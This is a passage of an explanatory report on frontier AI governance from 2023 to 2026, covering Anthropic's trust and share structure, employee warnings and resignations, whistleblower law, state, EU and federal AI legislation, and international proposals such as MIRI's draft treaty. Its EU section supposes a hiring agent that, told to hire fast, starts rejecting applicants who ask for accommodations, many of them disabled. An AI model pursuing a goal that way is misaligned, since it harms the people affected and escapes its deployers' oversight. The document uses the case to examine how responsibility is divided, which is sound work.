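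The Trust comes closest to having a veto when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models are already dangerous. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report. This requirement could become important in a close race, when the company is most likely to rely on that argument.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public may limit the Trust further. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 26 October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to overturn their board's decision, while Anthropic's employees would have a formal way to do something similar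 if the founders agreed. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

### The right to warn

Employees can alert outsiders to a danger only if they are free to talk about it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left OpenAI in April 2024, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

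Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would not do so, and it released former employees from the promise unless it was part of a mutual agreement. Kokotajlo's refusal and a journalist's report led to a change that helped hundreds of other people, most of whom had taken no risk themselves.

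On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had ties to Google DeepMind. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported their complaint that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out. Existing whistleblower laws mostly protected people who reported illegal conduct, the signatories argued, while much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to:

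1. stop using contracts or threats to people's shares to prevent criticism about risks;
2. let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
3. let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Anthropic now meets the first request and part of the second. Its policy rules out agreements that stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. But those reports stay inside the company, and the policy doesn't protect someone who publishes confidential information as a last resort. The policy does require the company to show the unredacted version of each Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

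### Resignations and staff letters

Other employees tried to influence their companies by leaving, or by signing letters while they stayed. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several of the best-known cases, and *AI safety shake-up* (10News) covers the departures of February 2026.

| Date | Who acted | What they said or asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
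| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton left Google | Wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI | Hinton became one of the best-known scientists warning of extinction |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI | Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | OpenAI broke up the safety team they had led; Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded another AI company |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI | Sharma said "the world is in peril"; Hitzig compared OpenAI's mistakes to Facebook's | Press coverage, but no announced change of policy |
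| February 2026 | Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter | Asked their leaders to refuse certain military uses of AI | OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon |
| July 2026 | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter | Asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development | At least one congressman endorsed it |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon left Anthropic | Urged other researchers to demand different conditions | Leading politicians in both US parties responded |

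Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the employees who signed the February letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asked their own leaders to refuse as well. They argued that officials were playing on each company's fear that the others would give in, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter was meant to counter this by showing where staff stood, though it could not commit their employers. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement respected both limits.

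*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published in July, asked the government, not their employers, to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Their names made the letter harder for politicians to ignore, but it puts little pressure on a chief executive who has signed it. A week later, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, cited the letter in calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

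Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. In a post quoted by Huamani (2026) in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, but kept his OpenAI shares. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for the company.

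Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but expected competitive pressure to make it cut corners. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News objected in a Fortune article (2026) that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had disclosed no private information about wrongdoing. That is a fair description of the post, but three of Anthropic's own safety researchers publicly supported its main claims, which showed that such fears were not confined to people who had left.

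More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post, compared with about 6 million for Leike's and 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg gives two reasons for the difference: the public had turned against data centres during 2026, and repetition can make a claim seem more plausible. Neither reason makes Coxon's warning more accurate. Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, but he had already been working on it, so Coxon probably only added urgency.

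### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them or use a contract to silence them if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

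These employees can report to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. SB 53 turned part of the *Right to Warn* letter into law, including protection for some reports about conduct that is dangerous but legal.

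These provisions do not cover contractors or most employees who work on making models more capable. A wider California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities, but it does not help someone worried about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also does not protect people who go to the press or post on social media. It would probably not have protected Coxon, because he worked on training models, published his warning on X and alleged no violation.

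A federal bill would close some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It would protect contractors and employees in any role when they tell the government or their company about serious dangers or violations of federal law. Companies could not use contracts to remove that protection. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

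### Join, stay or leave

Researchers who worry about AI disagree about whether to work for the companies building it. Supporters argue that some safety work requires access to unreleased models and enormous computing power, and that careful people should be present when companies make decisions. Opponents argue that companies use safety staff to reassure the public, and that safety work can make a dangerous product easier to sell.

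Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Coxon said Anthropic's staff likewise believe that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. If the staff of several companies each believe this about their own employer, at most one group can be right.

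Resignations also change the makeup of the staff. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees would sign a letter demanding a pause. If 100 of them resign and only 10 of their replacements would sign, support falls from 30% to 21%. Those who leave may gain a public voice, but they lose access to confidential information and their say as employees in later disputes.

The evidence on whether employees can make AI companies safer from inside consists mostly of individual cases. Leike led a safety team at OpenAI and wrote when he left that it had struggled to get computing power, which is evidence against relying on inside influence. Anthropic's own staff built its stronger filters against biological misuse, which is evidence for it. Kokotajlo got results by leaving, but his complaint was about a specific contract that OpenAI could easily change. These cases are also a biased sample, because resignations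 make the news, while an employee who quietly persuades a manager to delay a release usually leaves no public record.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that departures can also interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues. But the 2023 letter is still the clearest case of a frontier developer's staff forcing a decision within days, and the employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Researchers who quit to slow AI down could not expect the same offer from a rival unless they were willing to continue the same work there.

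## Laws and the parties they bind, 2023 to 2026

A law can bind a company whatever its directors, investors and staff want, but legislators first have to define who must obey it. AI laws do this in three main ways. Some cover anyone who trains a model above a certain size, usually measured by *training compute*, the number of calculations used to train it. Some cover companies whose revenue or research spending exceeds a set amount. Others assign duties by role, for example to the *provider* that puts an AI system on the market and the *deployer* that uses it at work.

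Suppose a start-up with 40 employees builds a dangerous hacking agent on a model rented from a large developer. A law based on training compute binds the developer but not the start-up, which trained nothing. A law based on revenue also misses the start-up. A law based on roles can reach both companies, but it has to divide the duties between them, and it may also burden thousands of businesses that use AI harmlessly.

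### California's first attempt

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined the models it covered mainly by training compute. A model was covered if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further on new data, would also have become a developer under the bill if it used enough computing and spent more than $10 million on that computing.

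Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol with any secrets removed. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for anything except training and testing. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

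For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off.

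California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of where people used a model, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. But he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

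Meeting his two objections would require different laws. Covering small models would bind many more developers, while judging a model by the setting in which it is used would move duties from developers to users. Neither objection is a good reason to leave developers of the largest models without a legal duty of care in the meantime. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, made a similar complaint. Legal Dive quotes his reply that the companies now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

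### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) drew a different lesson from SB 1047, arguing that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

They argue partly that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers if it spends longer reasoning. The bill's threshold covered only the compute used in training, so it left out the compute used for this reasoning. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

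Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on a successful training run, 2 × 10²⁵ on an earlier run that failed, and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating artificial text for the model to learn from. The total is 7 × 10²⁵ if only the successful run counts and 1.1 × 10²⁶ if all three count, so the same model could be exempt in one state and covered in another. A law could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous abilities, but companies would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

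Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, creating a system more dangerous than any one of them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law covering anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on developing general-purpose AI. Such a company might have to report regularly on new abilities and precautions across everything it trains or uses, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. They compare this to banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

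They are even more critical of laws that regulate each use of AI. Under HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered in 2025, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a rough measure is good enough for a first step. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes using them only to choose which models to test, and restricting a model only if the tests find danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that a developer can estimate compute before training starts and an inspector can verify it afterwards. A revenue threshold lacks the first advantage because a well-funded company may train a dangerous model before it has anything to sell, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's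 spending test would cover such a company.

Their proposal works less well for small companies that build on other people's models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe how users can make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time, better tools, or restricted data such as undisclosed software flaws. Groups with few resources, which a $1 billion threshold would not cover, have already built systems that find security vulnerabilities this way, and anyone can copy the method once it is published.

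Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, company-based regulation might not be enough, though they think it would still be necessary. They admit they have no very good answer for what else would be needed. Their approach has a practical advantage under the ability test, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can plainly afford an audit.

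### What three states passed

Newsom signed California's next law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that even the smaller developers must publish a report on each frontier model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework.

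SB 53 left out the central duty in SB 1047, which was to take reasonable care and withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Before passing SB 53, the legislature cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law firm ZwillGen says developers generally have 15 days to report an incident.

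New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
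| Threshold for the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases | 72 hours |
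| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

Illinois revived the audit requirement from SB 1047. Its SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years later than they would have under SB 1047.

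Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The criticism is fair to SB 53 but less fair to the European Union's law, which requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks they find.

### What a state can control

California has more power over AI than most countries, because so many leading developers are based there. Governor Gavin Newsom said in 2024 that it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A state can demand documents from companies that do business in its territory, fine them and protect their employees. But California has little power over a developer in Beijing that does no business in the state, and the US Constitution limits how much it can burden trade with other states. It also lacks the classified intelligence and weapons expertise that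 some of the most important safety tests require.

State laws can also conflict. The Center for Data Innovation warns that legal definitions of a frontier model may diverge further, and wants Congress to have a federal body develop a common definition. Companies make a similar argument for *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

Congress has considered preempting state AI laws but had not done so for frontier safety by November 2026. By then, New York had already opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. States can therefore still regulate frontier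 safety, though Congress could preempt their laws at any time.

### Duties by role in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to companies anywhere in the world if they sell AI in the EU or if people there use their AI's output. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act's three main roles. A model provider develops a general-purpose model. A system provider builds an application, often on somebody else's model, and a deployer uses that application.

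Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on the model enough information for a "good understanding" of its abilities and limits. Stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. The provider must test such a model, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law.

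The Act's code of practice adds detail for providers that choose to follow it. They must always assess four dangers: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or withhold it. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act.

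On paper, the EU's rules are much stronger than California's SB 53. The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, 600 times SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. But providers largely choose their own tests and safeguards and decide for themselves whether a risk is acceptable. The duty to hold back a dangerous model therefore depends on regulators being able to tell when a provider has misjudged a risk.

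### One agent and three companies

The Act's roles work best when each company can manage its own share of the risk. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this division of responsibility fails for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

A developer in California trains a general-purpose model, and a software company in Berlin uses it to build a recruitment agent. A retailer in Lyon buys the agent to fill 200 jobs. It gives the agent access to its email and calendar, tells it to hire as quickly as possible, and lets it reject applicants without anyone's approval. Applicants who request changes to their interview arrangements take longer to hire, so the agent starts to reject them, including many disabled people.

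| Company | What it controls | What it cannot see | Its main duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and general safeguards | The retailer's instructions and applicants | Reduce systemic risks, and explain the model's abilities and limits |
| Software company | The agent's tools, warnings and stop button | The details of the model's training, and how the retailer will use the agent | Manage foreseeable risks, and design the agent so that people can oversee it |
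| Retailer | The agent's goal and permissions | Why the agent rejects people | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff, and suspend use if a risk appears |

The developer tests for systemic risks such as cyberattacks, and unfair hiring at one retailer is too small to count as one. The developer warns the software company only that the model sometimes pursues goals in unexpected ways. The software company tests the agent on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong. It advises the retailer to have someone review rejections, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not clearly require deployers to carry out such oversight measures. The retailer's staff see a list of rejections, each of which looks reasonable. By the time a manager notices the pattern and presses the stop button, the agent has already sent the letters and filled the jobs.

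This is the problem of many hands across three companies, and oversight is divided too. A national authority would investigate the agent, while the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, would be responsible for the model. If one company had made both, the AI Office would oversee both. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that one central body, such as the AI Office, pool the information companies already have to report.

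Discrimination law would make the retailer answerable to the applicants, which gives it a reason to check the agent's decisions even if it doesn't understand the model. But compensation comes only after the harm, and the Act's preventive duties for recruitment systems don't begin until December 2027. A law like SB 53 would bind only the developer, the company furthest from the applicants.

### Moving the duty to Washington

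In June 2026 two frontier developers asked Congress for a federal law. OpenAI published its proposal on 2 June and Anthropic published its own on 10 June. They disagreed mainly over whether a government agency should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI wanted Congress to build on the laws in California, New York and Illinois and then preempt state laws on the same risks. It also wanted the most capable models to undergo a compulsory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests models with developers' consent. Under OpenAI's proposal, it could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for finishing an evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty.

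Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined OpenAI's proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Khan's main criticism is that it would restrain companies least when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI could evaluate four models before the deadline and developers submitted six, two could go on sale without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension in such cases. OpenAI's approach keeps a single government office from deciding what companies may publish, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim, but reports and lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe.

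Khan also worries that Congress would adopt the quick parts of OpenAI's plan first. It could preempt state laws at once, but there is no agreed test yet for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, and even agreeing on definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. OpenAI did want CAISI to build up its expertise before the evaluations became compulsory, and wanted preemption only once the federal framework was in place.

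Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government legal authority to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic opposed preempting state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal.

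Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The description was out of date by December, when three serious proposals in Congress included a regulator with blocking powers. The accusation is harder to dismiss, because large developers can afford compliance more easily than a rival that has just crossed the threshold. But the revenue and spending limits would exempt most start-ups.

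The government may already be using a similar power informally. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, a law would help partly by forcing officials to state their criteria and letting companies challenge them.

### Whether the agencies could do the work

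CAISI would need much more money and expertise under either proposal. Congress allotted CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024. Khan reports that a bipartisan draft bill in the House, the Great American AI Act, implies about $100 million a year. Split among roughly five frontier developers, that is $20 million each, or $5 million per model if each developer submitted four models a year. The real amount would be smaller, because CAISI would also have to write standards, certify private assessors and work out how to measure self-improving AI.

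Khan thinks the harder problem is hiring experts and obtaining secure computers for classified tests. Few people outside the companies know how to evaluate frontier models, so CAISI would probably have to recruit from the firms it examines. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop some of its methods with the companies, which would let them influence the tests they had to pass. Khan recommends that CAISI keep the final say over its methods and publish them. Khan adds that the government could carry out the audits itself because there are so few developers to examine, and that this might be quicker than creating an industry of private auditors.

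The agency would need more expertise to block a release than to comment on one, because it would need evidence strong enough to defend its decision in court. Anthropic's ambiguous results on biological weapons show how hard such evidence can be to get. If its tests were weak, an agency might block very little even with full legal power.

The EU's AI Office already has many of the legal powers to regulate AI, but recruiting staff can be difficult. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it had 125 staff in late 2025 across six units, some of which promote AI instead of regulating it. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies.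 The AI Office cannot expect to match the companies' salaries, but it could match Britain's.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover systems already in use. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

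The new department would have the clearest legal power of any agency in these proposals, but it would start without experienced staff, and Congress would have to fund it. A pause might be simpler to enforce than a safety standard, because inspectors could look for large training runs without first judging how dangerous each model was. The ban on precursor traits would again raise the problem of measurement, because officials would have to show that a particular system had one. Even a well-staffed department could enforce the ban only against developers subject to American law.

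## Agreements between states, 2023 to 2026

Because no country's ban can stop developers abroad, some writers focus on agreements between states rather than national law. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

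This reasoning applies only to dangers that cross borders. A French court can deal with a retailer's unfair hiring agent whatever other countries do, but no country's law can protect its people from an AI system that escapes control elsewhere.

### What an agreement needs

An agreement to restrain AI needs parties, a limit, a way to check compliance and a response to violations. The parties must include every state that could host a frontier developer, or be strong enough to stop the states that stay out. The limit must be on something inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips in a building, rather than on "human control". The 1972 convention against biological weapons had parties and a clear ban but no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

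Chips are the easiest part of AI to control, because frontier training takes thousands of them and few places can make them. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and much of the specialised memory comes from South Korea. The finished chips are also concentrated, mostly in two countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Their governments could therefore restrict about 90% of that computing power.

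The United States has begun to organise supplier countries through Pax Silica, an initiative it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the Netherlands and the EU. The initiative is not meant to limit AI, but a limit on chips would need the help of many of the same countries.

### Four summits

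Britain hosted the first of a series of AI summits in November 2023, at Bletchley Park.

| Summit | What governments agreed | Who signed | Major powers that did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | That frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU | China, which took part |
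| Paris, February 2025 | To make AI inclusive and sustainable | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | To spread AI's benefits and cooperate voluntarily | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None |

None of these documents was binding on states, and the ones that the United States and China both signed, at Bletchley and New Delhi, required neither to change anything. Governments came closest to setting a limit in Seoul, where they planned to prepare proposals for thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, while Britain said the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national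 security.

The summits achieved more in other ways. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley meeting, where governments backed an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Companies made their own commitments in Seoul.

Separately from the summits, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, drew up a binding treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. States that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the treaty exempts national security and sets no limit on how powerful a model may be.

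### The deadline for red lines

On 22 September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that nobody may permit, whatever the benefit. The call asked governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them, but it left the choice of lines to the governments.

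Less than four weeks before the red lines deadline, governments had not reached an agreement. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still asking for common limits and independent verification in September. On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If they took the full year, they would finish almost eleven months after the deadline.

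On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron's office published a narrower agreement, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French group that had helped to coordinate the red lines call, complained that it had no means of enforcement. An inspector could at least test a shutdown mechanism, but companies' promises do not bind states.

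Governments also disagree about what they want from an agreement. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, after receiving more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with little computing power may see a limit on frontier models as a way to stop it catching up. Pakistan told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Such countries will probably want access to AI in return for accepting limits.

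### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues offers them that access, though only to kinds of AI that the agreement permits. The agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council. Other powerful states could join the council later, but it would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly.

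| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research towards superintelligence, or research that would make cheating easier | Prohibited |
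| Using existing AI, and building specialised systems such as self-driving cars | Allowed |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. It is also below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The draft would therefore stop companies well behind the frontier as well as those leading it.

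The chip rule supports the limits on training. In 2025, 16 Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed, the 16 chips would pass 10²² operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could therefore train a modest model without approval on a small hidden cluster, but would struggle to complete a prohibited run unless many such clusters worked together.

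Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers to find existing chips. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to monitored chips until engineers developed reliable devices to report how the chips were being used. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

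Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on chips would fail without such restrictions. Better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited research, few enough for governments to check through interviews and whistleblowers.

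The coalition would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from states that did not join. If a state or group pursued superintelligence, the coalition would respond with diplomacy and sanctions and then, if necessary, use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. Those means could include the airstrikes that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful technology, end America's lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers they could abuse. They answer that the present race is more likely than their plan to lead to tyranny, because whoever builds an obedient superintelligence could gain unrivalled power. But they also believe developers are not on course to make a superintelligence obedient, and an uncontrolled one would not give anyone that power. Their case for accepting the new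 government powers therefore rests mainly on the danger of extinction.

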